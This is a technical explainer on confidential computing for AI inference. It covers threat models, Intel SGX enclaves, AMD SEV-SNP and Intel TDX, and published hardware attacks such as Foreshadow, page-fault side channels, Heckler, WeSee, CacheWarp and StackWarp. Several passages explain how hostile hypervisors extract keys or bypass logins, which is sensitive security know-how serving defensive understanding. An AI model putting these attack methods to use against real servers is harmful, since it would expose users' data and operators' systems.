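# Confidential Computing and Trusted Execution Environments for AI Workloads

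## What confidential computing protects, and from whom

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for running a program on somebody else's computer without letting the computer's owner read the program's data or interfere with its work. The processor isolates part of the machine, encrypts that part's memory, and signs a statement of which software it loaded there, so that a remote customer can check the software before sending anything secret. Cloud companies offer these features on their server processors, and since 2023 some of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large AI models have had them too.

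### What lies open in an AI server's memory

A server that runs a large language model keeps the model's weights in memory. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's involvement. Memory also holds users' prompts, which may contain contracts, source code or medical questions, and the outputs the model is generating in reply.

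The server also holds the KV cache. As a model reads a prompt, it computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in every layer. The server stores them so that the model does not have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. A person cannot read the prompt directly from these numbers, but an attacker can reconstruct it. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of how companies serve these models, describes three attacks that each recover a user's input from cached keys and values. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), production systems typically encrypt the user's connection but store the cache, and pass it between machines, in plaintext.

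Disk encryption protects data on a stolen disk, and TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, protects data on a tapped cable, but neither protects data during computation. A processor has to multiply the actual numbers, so the server decrypts the prompt and the weights before it starts work, and the protection disappears at that moment (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Engineers call data in this state "data in use", as opposed to data at rest or in transit.

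On a cloud server, a hypervisor runs virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. An ordinary hypervisor can read and write all the memory and registers of every virtual machine it runs, so data in use is exposed to it. Cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and segmented networks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, objects that such controls are administrative, since they govern what employees may do but leave the hypervisor's access in place.

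### The trusted execution environment

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines the field as the protection of data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a region of a computer that hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system and the operator's tools. In outline, the processor fetches encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key that no software outside the TEE can obtain. It computes on the plaintext inside the chip, then encrypts the result before writing it back to memory.

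A TEE guarantees confidentiality, integrity and attestation. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot view the data while the program uses it. Integrity means that they cannot change the data or the code unnoticed. The operator cannot secretly swap in a cheaper model, for example, so a customer can trust the answer. Attestation means that the machine can show a remote party what it is running. The chip computes a cryptographic hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key rooted in the hardware. A program called a verifier then compares the resulting attestation report with the expected values.

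The Consortium lists attestation as an optional property of a TEE, but its definition of confidential computing has required attestation since a revision in November 2022. The stricter wording makes sense for rented machines, because a customer who cannot check an attestation report has to trust the operator's claim that the TEE exists.

*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, points out that a TEE does not hide the program's initial code, as many people would expect it to, because the host loads that code unencrypted. A model owner who put the weights into the startup image would therefore expose them to the operator. The owner has to send the weights encrypted, after the machine has passed attestation.

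### The parties and the threat model

Four parties have a stake in an AI server of this kind. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret, and the user wants to keep the prompts and answers secret. The cloud operator runs the machine, and the chip maker designs the processor and holds the keys that attestation relies on. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the TEE as a way to separate who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. But a company that serves its own model from its own data centre is both model owner and operator, which leaves the user as the only outsider.

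The standard threat model assumes the worst case, a hostile host, without accusing any particular company. The host includes the operator and everything the operator controls, from boot firmware to hypervisor. According to Asad and colleagues, such a host can read and write any memory on the machine, choose which physical memory backs a virtual machine, interrupt, pause or snapshot the virtual machine, and impersonate its disks and network cards. Even then, the hardware should keep data secret and expose tampering. The model also treats other tenants, storage and networks as untrusted.

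The customer must still trust the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. It includes the processor, its firmware, the chip maker's handling of its keys, and the customer's own program. Asad and colleagues, whose company works in this field, acknowledge that confidential computing replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

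Denial of service is out of scope. A host that controls the power switch can always stop the program, and no encryption changes that.

TEEs protect only partly against side channels, through which an attacker infers secrets from a program's timing, power use or memory accesses. The Consortium gives the example of a program that works through a secret number bit by bit and performs an extra addition for every 1. An observer who closely records the processor's power use can detect each addition and recover the whole number, even though it never leaves the TEE. Timing the program reveals only the ratio of 0s to 1s, but that leaves far fewer numbers to try. The programmer can prevent both attacks by adding a dummy addition for every 0, so the Consortium considers chip makers and software developers jointly responsible for addressing side channels. Language models are also vulnerable. *LLMs in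 Cloud* describes an attack on unprotected machines that infers tokens from how a model's first step accesses the processor's cache. A TEE that shares such a cache with other software does not automatically close this channel.

Authorities disagree about whether confidential computing should protect against physical attacks. The Consortium counts basic ones as in scope, such as extracting data from chilled memory modules and monitoring the memory bus, and excludes only lengthy or invasive ones such as scraping chips. Asad and colleagues put monitoring the memory bus outside the threat model of AMD's design, and ANSSI reports that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks. Schneier, writing about an attack that used an interposer (a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot), says that physical access is exactly what these products are supposed to withstand. The chip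 makers' narrower scope matters most to a buyer because they decide what to build and fix. Under that scope, the customer trusts the cloud company to secure the building but not to run the hypervisor, an odd result that Asad and colleagues acknowledge.

ANSSI concludes from these exclusions and a decade of published attacks that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers worried about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware. It still recommends enabling confidential computing as an extra layer, because it makes some attacks harder, including an administrator reading memory directly. This is compatible with the goal of the Consortium, which wants to make attacks by the operator uneconomic and says that absolute security does not exist. Whether an attack is uneconomic depends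 on what is in memory, since a frontier model could be worth an expensive attack that one person's chat would not justify.

### Honest hardware, dishonest code

A TEE protects a program from its surroundings but does not make the program trustworthy. Suppose a company serves a model from a TEE, and one line of its server code sends a copy of every prompt to a logging machine elsewhere. The chip still hashes this code and signs a valid attestation report. The company can then collect every prompt, even though the cloud operator sees none of them.

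Asad and colleagues make the same point about a backdoored system image, which the hardware measures correctly without revealing the backdoor. A measurement identifies the code but doesn't show what it does, so somebody has to read the code to find out. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, says that its Model Vault product hides customers' data even from Cohere, and Kerner reports that the company plans to publish the serving software so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak anything. Code written in good faith can also be insecure, and ANSSI warns that confidential computing does not fix weak passwords or a database that accepts an attacker's commands.

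### The cryptographic alternatives

Two branches of cryptography pursue the same aim without relying on a TEE. With homomorphic encryption, a server computes directly on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can open. In secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold a fragment of the data and compute a joint result without any of them seeing the whole. Both rely on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip maker, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude. The newest results for homomorphic encryption are consistent with this. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, took 544 seconds on an NVIDIA H100 GPU to generate a single token, after 4,630 seconds processing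 the prompt. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running a 128-token input through all the layers of a much larger model on one H100, 4.51 times faster than the 1,651.9 seconds a rival system took, which works out at about six minutes. That might be fast enough for an overnight batch of short documents, but not for a conversation. Homomorphic encryption by itself also doesn't let the user check that the server ran the agreed computation, which a TEE does. The Consortium notes that engineers can combine the approaches, though this usually slows the computation further.

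### From trusted computing to confidential computing

The ideas behind attestation come from the personal computer. Around 2000, the PC industry designed the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that stores keys and records hashes of the software a machine loads as it starts. The Trusted Computing Group, whose members included Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD, took over the specifications in April 2003. A TPM can guarantee that a machine booted into a known state. The Swiss cybersecurity centre NCSC observes that the machine will eventually load unknown software, which ends this assurance.

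Microsoft planned to go further with its Palladium project, later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. It would have given Windows isolated memory that even the operating system could not read, storage that only a particular program could unlock, protected paths to keyboard and screen, and remote attestation. Critics thought it would give film studios and software companies more control over a PC than its owner had. Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, named digital rights management, the technical enforcement of copying restrictions, as the original motive. In his example, a PC proves to Disney's server that it is running an approved media player, and only then receives a film and the use of a key to decrypt it. Model owners now use almost the same procedure to release weights to a rented cloud server, with the weights in place of the film and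 the server in place of the PC.

Anderson also feared remote censorship and documents that only one company's word processor could open. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized less of the design. He welcomed isolated memory and sealed storage as real gains in security. He objected to attestation because the design did not distinguish software that protects an owner from attackers from software that protects a computer from its owner. In the EFF announcement of his analysis, he objected to "treating computer owners themselves as the bad guys". With attestation, a website could require a report and turn away anyone using a browser it did not approve.

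Microsoft (2003) answered that users would decide which protected programs ran and that the system could not stop ordinary software from starting. It added that the design did not defend against hardware attacks by someone who controlled the machine. Chip makers state much the same exclusion today. Microsoft never shipped the full design.

The hardware continued under other names. Arm's TrustZone, which Anderson mentioned in 2003, splits a processor into a normal and a secure world, and it spread through phones and other small devices. ANSSI does not count TrustZone as confidential computing because it does not itself provide remote attestation. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) reached the market in 2015 and protect part of a single process, called an enclave. Early uses included playing copy-protected Blu-ray discs. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) followed in 2016 and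 encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine. This suits a cloud much better than SGX does because customers can move existing software into the virtual machine unchanged.

The move to the cloud changed the old dispute over hardware that restrains a machine's owner. In 2003 the owner was a PC user, but on a rented server it is the cloud company, and the customer wants that company restrained. Schoen had asked for a change that would let a PC owner overrule anyone who had loaded software or data onto the machine. In a data centre, that change would let the operator overrule every tenant, and confidential computing would lose its purpose.

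By 2019, companies that had once been under suspicion were marketing the technology as privacy protection. The Linux Foundation's *New Cross-Industry Effort to Advance Computational Trust and Security* (2019) announced plans for a Confidential Computing Consortium in August, and its *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) announced the consortium's formation on 17 October. The premier members were Alibaba, Arm, Google Cloud, Huawei, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. Neither AMD nor NVIDIA was among the founders.

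NVIDIA's confidential computing also grew out of technology for protecting films. Its GPUs already kept decrypted video frames in a protected region of memory, and only the display hardware could send data out of that region. NVIDIA engineers wondered whether they could hide computation in the same way. They built a partial version for the Ampere generation, which kept data secret but didn't hide code or prevent tampering. The next generation's H100 was the first GPU with a full confidential mode, which isolates GPU memory from the host and encrypts traffic to and from the GPU. NVIDIA released this mode for early access in July 2023 and for general use on single GPUs in 2024.

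## Process enclaves and the processor flaws that exposed them

An Intel SGX enclave covers only part of a process, and the rest of the program calls into it to work on secret data. Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* gives the example of a cloud service that processes confidential medical images. The code that decrypts and analyses the images runs in the enclave, while the code that receives and stores the encrypted files runs outside it, which keeps the trusted code small. Among the six platforms that Forough and colleagues compare, SGX has the narrowest trust boundary.

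### How an enclave works

An SGX processor reserves a region of memory and blocks all access to it from outside an enclave, including by the operating system, the hypervisor and attached devices. The region holds enclave code and data in 4-kilobyte blocks called pages. The operating system decides which enclave gets which page, although it is untrusted. The processor therefore keeps its own table of each page's owner and proper address and refuses any assignment that conflicts with the table, such as giving one page to two enclaves.

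To load an enclave, the operating system instructs the processor to copy the program's initial code and data into these pages. The processor hashes the contents during loading. When the operating system marks the enclave as complete, the processor fixes the hash as the enclave's measurement. In the original version of SGX, nobody can add pages after that. The processor also checks the developer's signature and stores a hash of the developer's public key, so an enclave has one identity for its exact contents and another for its author.

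Early SGX machines also required a token from an Intel enclave before starting an enclave from anyone else. Costan and Devadas found this the most troubling part of the design because it let Intel decide which companies could use the protection. Intel later allowed machine owners to choose a different approver.

Ordinary code enters the enclave through a special instruction that jumps to an entry point the developer chose in advance, so a hostile caller cannot skip a security check. Code inside the enclave has only the privileges of a normal application and cannot take over the machine. If an interrupt arrives, the processor saves its registers in enclave memory and fills them with dummy values before the operating system takes control. Another instruction later restores the registers and resumes the enclave code.

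Enclave memory does not survive a restart, so an enclave must seal any data it needs to keep, by encrypting it and giving the ciphertext to the operating system to store. The processor derives the sealing key from a secret in the chip and one of the enclave's two identities, which are based on its contents and its author. If the key is derived from the contents, only the identical program can use it, so an updated version could not decrypt the old version's data. A key derived from the author's identity also works for other enclaves by the same developer.

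Intel's Quoting Enclave, a program that signs the attestation reports of all other enclaves on the machine, also keeps its private signing key sealed on disk.

### Why SGX suited AI badly, and what changed

The first SGX processors reserved 128 MB of memory, of which enclaves could use about 93 MB. A model with 7 billion parameters at one byte each needs 7 GB, about 75 times as much. An enclave can outgrow the reserved memory because the operating system can move pages out to ordinary memory. The processor encrypts these pages and records a version number for each, so that nobody can alter a page or return an old copy unnoticed. Moving pages this way is tolerable for a program that rarely touches most of its data, but a typical language model reads all its weights for every token it generates, so nearly the whole 7 GB would have to be moved back into reserved memory and decrypted each time.

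Software was the other obstacle, because enclave code cannot call the operating system directly. It has to leave the enclave to open a file or send a network message, and it can't trust the reply, because a hostile operating system can return false answers that make the program corrupt its own memory. Developers had to split their programs in two and write the part inside the enclave to treat every reply as possibly hostile. Few wanted to do this for a machine-learning stack made of Python and several large numerical libraries.

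A library operating system avoids most of that work. This layer of code inside the enclave handles most of the program's requests and encrypts the files it stores. It passes only a few simple requests to the real operating system and checks the results. Haven, a research prototype from Microsoft, did this for Windows programs. Gramine, which began as Graphene-SGX, runs largely unmodified Linux programs and gives each process its own enclave. Occlum runs several processes inside one enclave, which makes starting a new process and passing data between processes much faster.

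In 2021, Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors raised the limit to as much as 512 GB of enclave memory per processor, but Intel dropped the hardware's freshness guarantee to reach that size. A company could use a library operating system on such a server to run an ordinary model runtime in an enclave. The runtime still had to use the CPU, because a GPU's memory lies outside the enclave. The company also had to trust far more code than SGX's designers had intended, and little of that code was written to hide its memory accesses.

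### Secrets in the pattern of page faults

SGX leaves the operating system in charge of the page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory. If the operating system marks a page as unavailable, the enclave's next access to it causes a page fault, and the processor reports the page number so that the operating system can fix the problem. A hostile operating system can cause these faults deliberately and log them to learn the order in which the enclave uses its pages, but it can't see their contents.

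*Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) explains the leak with a program that greets men and women using two different functions. If the functions are on different pages, the page fault reveals the user's gender. When two functions share a page, an attacker can usually distinguish them by the pages visited just before, and a sequence of two or three pages was typically enough.

They tested the idea on standard software running in Haven. They ran *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, a text of 39,719 words, through FreeType, a library that draws letters on the screen, and recovered the book exactly from a single run. All ten repetitions gave the same result. With the spell checker Hunspell, they recovered about 89 percent of the words exactly, after using a simple statistical model of English to choose between candidates. They also recovered recognizable outlines of JPEG images, because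 detailed parts of a picture cause more faults than plain ones.

The attack slowed FreeType by a factor of 3.7 over the whole book, but drawing 5 KB of text, about a screenful, took half a second instead of a fifth of a second, which a user might not notice. These timings are only indicative, since the researchers had no SGX processor and ran the Haven prototype on an ordinary one, but the leak follows from the design and does not depend on the speed.

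Xu and colleagues thought SGX's protections were adequate for the small security programs it was meant for, whose developers could be expected to avoid such patterns. But a library operating system makes it easy to bring in software whose developers never considered them. Later attacks were also more precise. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, describes how researchers used timer interrupts to stop an enclave after every instruction. One such attack, CopyCat, recovered a signing key from a single run just by counting instructions.

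### Foreshadow

Page-fault attacks depend on how the victim's code behaves, but Foreshadow, disclosed in August 2018, reads the enclave's memory directly and works even if the code has no flaws.

It exploits speculative execution. To save time, a processor starts executing instructions before it has determined whether they should run, and discards their results if they should not. But the discarded instructions may already have pulled data into the cache, the small fast memory on the chip, and that data stays there. Suppose one discarded instruction reads a secret byte and the next uses that byte to choose which of 256 memory locations to read. The chosen location is now in the cache and responds faster than the others, so an attacker who times them learns the byte.

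The Meltdown attack used this effect to read the memory of the operating system kernel. It failed against SGX because an outsider who reads enclave memory gets a dummy value instead of a fault. Foreshadow gets around the dummy value. According to Intel's *L1 Terminal Fault* (2018), when a page table marks a page as absent, the processor stops translating the address but may still speculatively compute a physical address from the leftover entry. If the innermost cache, L1, holds data for that address, the processor can pass the data on without the SGX check. The data is in plaintext because SGX encrypts memory only outside the chip.

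The attacker has to run code on the same processor core while the secret is in the L1 cache, but a hostile operating system can put the secret there itself. In *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (2019), Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues report that the instruction for bringing an evicted page back into the enclave leaves the whole page decrypted in L1. The operating system can therefore expose any enclave page to the attack without running the enclave. The basic attack requires no special privileges, so another customer of the same cloud could be a threat as well as its operator.

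The researchers then attacked Intel's own enclaves. They read the Quoting Enclave's sealing key from its memory and used it to decrypt the file on disk that held the machine's private attestation key. They then used the attestation key to sign reports for code running outside SGX, under their full control, and Intel's verification service accepted the reports. A model owner who relied on such a report would have sent the weights to the attacker.

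SGX's privacy features made this worse. To protect the machine owner's anonymity, its signatures proved that a genuine Intel processor had signed a report but did not identify which one. A verifier therefore could not distinguish reports made with a stolen key from honest ones, and *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) concluded that a single compromised machine could erode trust in all SGX machines.

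*SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) also obtained Intel's sealing and attestation keys through speculation, but it needed certain code patterns in the victim. It found these in most of the toolkits for building enclaves, including Graphene-SGX. Developers can remove such patterns, but only Intel could repair the flaw behind Foreshadow. Intel's update to microcode, the processor's internal firmware, clears secrets from the L1 cache when the processor leaves an enclave. Intel also gave patched machines new sealing and attestation keys as part of a process called TCB recovery.

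### Later attacks and SGX in 2026

The repair did not last. In the 2020 paper *CacheOut*, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues extracted attestation keys from a fully updated machine that Intel's service rated as trusted. They also set up a Twitter bot that signed reports for anyone who asked. Other researchers broke into enclaves without using speculative execution.

| Attack | Cause | What leaked | Fix |
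|---|---|---|---|
| Plundervolt (2019) | Privileged software lowers the processor's voltage until it miscalculates inside the enclave | RSA and AES keys; the errors also caused memory corruption in bug-free code | Firmware and microcode updates that lock the voltage setting |
| SGAxe (2020) | Data leaving the L1 cache passes through a buffer that speculative instructions can read | Attestation keys | Microcode update and new attestation keys |
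| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Reading undefined parts of the interrupt controller returns leftover data, with no speculation involved | AES, RSA and attestation keys | Microcode update and changes to Intel's SGX software |
| Downfall (2023) | An instruction that gathers scattered values speculatively passes on old data from an internal buffer | Contents of vector registers, including AES keys | Microcode update that blocks the forwarding |

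The Plundervolt attack did not break attestation, though *Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs* considers it plausible that a well-engineered version of the attack could have done so. The fix for Downfall particularly slows numerical software, which relies on vector instructions. Intel warned that some workloads could lose up to half their speed.

Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues exploited such a flaw in a working system, the Secret Network blockchain, which used SGX to hide the data in its contracts. All the network's enclaves shared one 32-byte seed. The researchers registered a single vulnerable server and extracted the seed using the flaw behind ÆPIC Leak and a related one. They could then have decrypted the private state of every contract on the network, though they tested this only on their own transactions. Model weights have the same weakness, because every server that runs the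 model holds the same copy.

None of the four flaws in the table still affects a server with current patches. Intel dropped SGX from new consumer Core processors in 2021, which also ended protected Ultra HD Blu-ray playback on newer PCs. Xeon servers still support SGX. The messaging service Signal uses it to find which of a user's contacts have accounts without seeing the address book, and Intel's confidential VMs depend on an SGX enclave to sign their attestation reports. For complete AI services, Forough and colleagues consider confidential VMs a better fit, although they have a larger TCB.

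On 31 March 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a root key of SGX's sealing system from Gemini Lake, a low-power consumer chip. That key protects other keys that are burned into the hardware, so no microcode update can repair the damage. At the time, nobody had shown the same attack on a current server processor.

### Hyperthreading, constant-time code and large models

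Hyperthreading lets two programs run on one core at the same time and share its L1 cache. Clearing the cache when an enclave exits does not help if an attacker on the other thread reads it while the enclave is still running. Intel made attestation reports show whether hyperthreading is on so that a verifier can reject machines that have it on. Intel considers Foreshadow fully fixed for SGX when the microcode update is installed and hyperthreading is off, but turning hyperthreading off without the update is not enough.

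How much speed is lost by switching off hyperthreading depends on the workload. ServeTheHome, a site that tests servers, wrote in 2018 that hyperthreading often improved its workloads by 30 percent, so switching it off would slow them by nearly a quarter. A model runtime may lose less, since one thread of dense matrix arithmetic can keep a core busy. But switching off hyperthreading doesn't prevent attacks that use page faults or voltage changes, because they don't depend on another thread running on the same core.

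Constant-time code executes the same instructions and touches the same addresses whatever the secret is, so the page faults an attacker logs are always the same. Good constant-time versions of AES and other cryptographic routines exist. For general programs, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues list tools that run both sides of every branch or shuffle data around in memory, which usually makes the programs considerably slower. These defenses would not have stopped Foreshadow, which read the secrets directly.

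Much of a language model is already close to constant-time, because multiplying matrices takes the same steps for any prompt. One exception is the first step, which looks up each token in a table. In Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, each row of this table holds 4,096 two-byte numbers and fills two pages, so the page numbers alone would reveal nearly all of the prompt. The runtime could hide the lookup by reading the entire table every time. The table is about 1 GB, and the model already reads some 15 GB of other weights for each new token, so the extra reading is tolerable. Finding every such lookup is harder, because the runtime includes a tokenizer, a cache manager and several libraries from different developers.

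Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, are even harder to protect. The choice of sub-networks depends on the text and determines which memory pages the processor reads. Running every sub-network would hide that choice, but it would eliminate the reduction in computation that the design is meant to provide.

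## Confidential virtual machines and attacks by the host

A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a TEE that contains a complete virtual machine, including its operating system. A company can take the Linux image it already uses to run a model and move it into a confidential VM almost unchanged. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues note that cloud companies market the two main designs, AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, as a drop-in way to run such images on untrusted machines.

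A confidential virtual machine has a much larger TCB than an enclave, because the owner has to trust an entire kernel, its drivers and every service in the image. An attacker who breaks into one of these over the network may reach the weights from inside the virtual machine, where the hardware doesn't protect them.

The change also moved where hostile input arrives. Unlike in an enclave, a program in a confidential VM can trust its kernel, because the customer chose it. But the kernel can't trust the hypervisor or the virtual disks and network cards that the hypervisor provides. Linux developers had written most of the kernel for machines with a trusted hypervisor.

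Page faults still leak information, as they did with SGX. The kernel in a confidential VM manages its own page tables, but a second set of tables translates the VM's addresses into real physical ones, and the host can make pages unavailable there.

### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD built its design in three steps. The first version, SEV, encrypted each VM's memory with a separate key but did not protect its registers. When a VM needs a service from the hypervisor or an interrupt arrives, the processor pauses the VM, saves its registers in memory and passes control to the hypervisor. Under SEV, the hypervisor could read the saved registers. SEV-ES added encryption for them in 2017.

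A hostile hypervisor could still do damage without decrypting anything. As Asad and colleagues explain, it could point one of the VM's addresses at a different physical page, map two addresses to the same page, or put back an old copy of a page. Encryption does not prevent these attacks, because the hypervisor only changes which ciphertext the VM reads.

SEV-SNP added the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which has an entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. The entry records the page's owner and the address in the VM where the page belongs. The hardware checks the table whenever anything accesses memory. If the hypervisor tries to write to a VM's page, the hardware blocks the write. If the hypervisor moves the page to another address in the VM, the entry no longer matches and the VM gets a fault that it can catch. Each entry takes 16 bytes, so a server with a terabyte of memory needs a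 table of about 4 GB. That is far too big to keep on the chip, so the table sits in ordinary memory, which its own entries have to protect.

A security co-processor, a small Arm core on the AMD chip, fills in the table. It runs firmware signed by AMD and starts before the main cores. It also generates the VMs' encryption keys, creates and shuts down VMs, and signs attestation reports. The hypervisor can send it commands but cannot read its internal state.

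For each VM, the co-processor keeps an encrypted page with the VM's measurement and its policy, which includes whether debugging is allowed. If it is, the hypervisor can ask the co-processor to decrypt the VM's memory, which helps developers during testing. A production VM's policy forbids debugging, and the attestation report shows this. Several of the attacks below end with the hypervisor switching debugging on.

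### Intel TDX, Arm CCA and AWS Nitro Enclaves

Intel's design runs the TDX module, software signed by Intel, on the main cores instead of a separate co-processor. The module runs in a special processor mode and in reserved memory that the hypervisor cannot access. The hypervisor must call the module to create a confidential VM, give it a page of memory or run it. When the VM pauses, the module saves the VM's register contents where the hypervisor cannot access them and clears the processor's registers before returning control to the hypervisor.

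The module also holds the page tables for the VM's private memory and a record of each physical page's owner, so no page can belong to two VMs. The VM exchanges data with the outside through separate shared memory, whose page tables the hypervisor controls. AMD instead lets the hypervisor write the second set of page tables and checks every use of them against the RMP. In both designs, the hypervisor decides which physical pages a VM receives.

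Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is closer to Intel's design. *DevLore* (2024) describes how CCA adds two "worlds", realm and root, to TrustZone's existing two. Confidential VMs run in the realm world under a thin manager, and the most privileged firmware runs alone in the root world. The ordinary hypervisor stays in the normal world and cannot access either of those worlds.

An AWS Nitro Enclave, unlike an SGX enclave, is a separate virtual machine. A customer creates it from some of the cores and memory of a VM they already rent. It has no disk, no network connection and no way to log in, and only a local channel connects it to the original VM. This protects secrets from the customer's own administrators and from malware on the original VM. But Amazon's hypervisor enforces the separation and Amazon signs the attestation, so a customer who distrusts Amazon gains much less than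 from SEV-SNP or TDX.

### What the host still controls

The host keeps considerable power over a confidential VM because it has to manage the server. It decides when each virtual processor runs and on which core, delivers interrupts, assigns physical memory pages, changes processor settings and supplies the boot firmware. Researchers have used each of these powers in attacks.

The hypervisor's control over scheduling mostly helps it carry out other attacks. With a technique called SEV-Step, it can interrupt a VM after every instruction, and so choose the exact moment to interfere in some other way. Its control over page placement does more harm. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) describes an attack in which the hypervisor moves a VM's encrypted pages around in memory to test guesses about their contents.

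### Interrupts and exceptions

An interrupt makes a processor stop what it is doing and run a handler in the kernel. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor delivers interrupts from disks, timers and network cards, and its operator has no reason to fake any. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed with two attacks, Heckler and WeSee, that a malicious hypervisor can use fake interrupts to compromise a confidential virtual machine.

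Heckler exploits an older way of making system calls in 32-bit Linux. Programs trigger interrupt number 128 to request a service from the kernel, which returns its answer in a register. If the hypervisor delivers that interrupt instead, the kernel behaves as though the running program had made a request and overwrites the register. If a login program is storing the result of a password check there, this can turn a rejection into an acceptance. The attack worked on SEV-SNP and TDX.

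WeSee affects only AMD processors. When a program in an SEV-SNP machine needs the hypervisor's help, the processor raises a special exception. The kernel's handler then copies the relevant registers into shared memory and copies the hypervisor's reply back. The researchers delivered this exception when the VM had not asked for help. The handler then copied secret values into shared memory or accepted values from the attacker, and by repeating this they could read and change the kernel's memory.

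According to SecurityWeek, the researchers bypassed authentication and gained root access on both AMD's and Intel's systems. AMD attributed the fault to the Linux kernel's support for SEV-SNP rather than to its processors. This is partly right, because the kernel's handlers accepted interrupts without the necessary checks, and Linux developers fixed the flaws in software. But the kernel is part of the customer's image, so despite the "drop-in" label, the customer has to install the fix and make sure that the verifier rejects measurements of older images.

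### Cache and processor settings

CacheWarp, published in November 2023, describes an attack in which a hypervisor discards a VM's recent writes. A processor writes new values to its cache first and copies them to main memory later. The hypervisor can use an old instruction that empties the cache without copying anything. Suppose a program sets a variable to "allowed" for one user and to "denied" for the next. If the hypervisor discards the second write, the program reads "allowed" again. The hypervisor doesn't need access to the plaintext, and memory encryption does not help, because the VM decrypts an old value that it wrote itself. AMD fixed Zen 3 processors with new microcode, and Zen 4 has the fix.

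StackWarp, which Zhang and colleagues disclosed in January 2026, interferes with the stack, the area of memory where a program stores local variables and return addresses. A return address is the location where execution continues after a function finishes. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. Because programs move this pointer constantly, processors have a small circuit, the stack engine, that keeps a running total of the movements so that the main arithmetic units don't have to.

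An undocumented setting turns the stack engine on and off, and on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors it affects both threads of a core. A hypervisor running on one thread can change the setting while a confidential VM runs on the other. The VM's data still reaches the stack, but the stack pointer does not move until later, so the VM continues with a pointer that is off by an amount the attacker chose. Zhang and colleagues measured shifts of up to 640 bytes from a single change. They found the flaw by flipping settings one bit at a time on one thread and checking for wrong results in a VM on the other.

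In their first demonstration, they stole an RSA-2048 private key from Intel's cryptographic library using one faulty signature. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. To save time, the library calculates a signature s of a message m separately for each prime and then combines the halves. The shifted pointer corrupted only the half for q. If e is the public exponent, sᵉ − m is then divisible by p but not by q, so the greatest common divisor of sᵉ − m and N is p. Anyone can compute that instantly, and dividing N by p gives q.

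In the second demonstration, the attackers logged in through OpenSSH, the standard remote-access program, without the password. They made it return early from a chain of nested functions, so it treated an inner function's result as the result of the whole login check. In the third, they made sudo, which grants administrator rights, read the wrong place on the stack when it looked up the current user's ID, and it found the root user's ID instead. In the fourth, they placed bytes of their choice in a buffer on the kernel's stack and moved the stack pointer there just before a function returned. The kernel used the bytes as return addresses, which gave the attackers control of the whole VM.

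StackWarp requires hyperthreading, so disabling hyperthreading stops the attack. AMD has also released a microcode fix, and on most affected server processors a verifier can tell from the attestation report whether a machine has it.

### Start-up and memory routing

The RMP's own entries protect it, but they cannot do so until they exist. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) calls this a catch-22. AMD's solution is to have the co-processor fill in the table while a temporary barrier keeps the main cores from writing to that part of memory.

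However, the barrier works at the memory controller, and the cores have caches in front of it. *RMPocalypse*, the researchers' summary, describes how a malicious hypervisor can place altered table entries in a core's cache before the co-processor starts. After the co-processor fills in the table correctly and AMD's firmware lifts the barrier, the core writes its cached entries over the correct ones in memory, giving the hypervisor control of part of the table.

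Later attacks corrupted the paths that carry the co-processor's own writes. A modern AMD server processor consists of several chips joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric, which sends each memory request to main memory or to a device such as a network card. The co-processor sets the routes to main memory and locks them. The boot firmware, or BIOS, sets the routes to devices, because only the motherboard's maker knows which devices the board has. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted.

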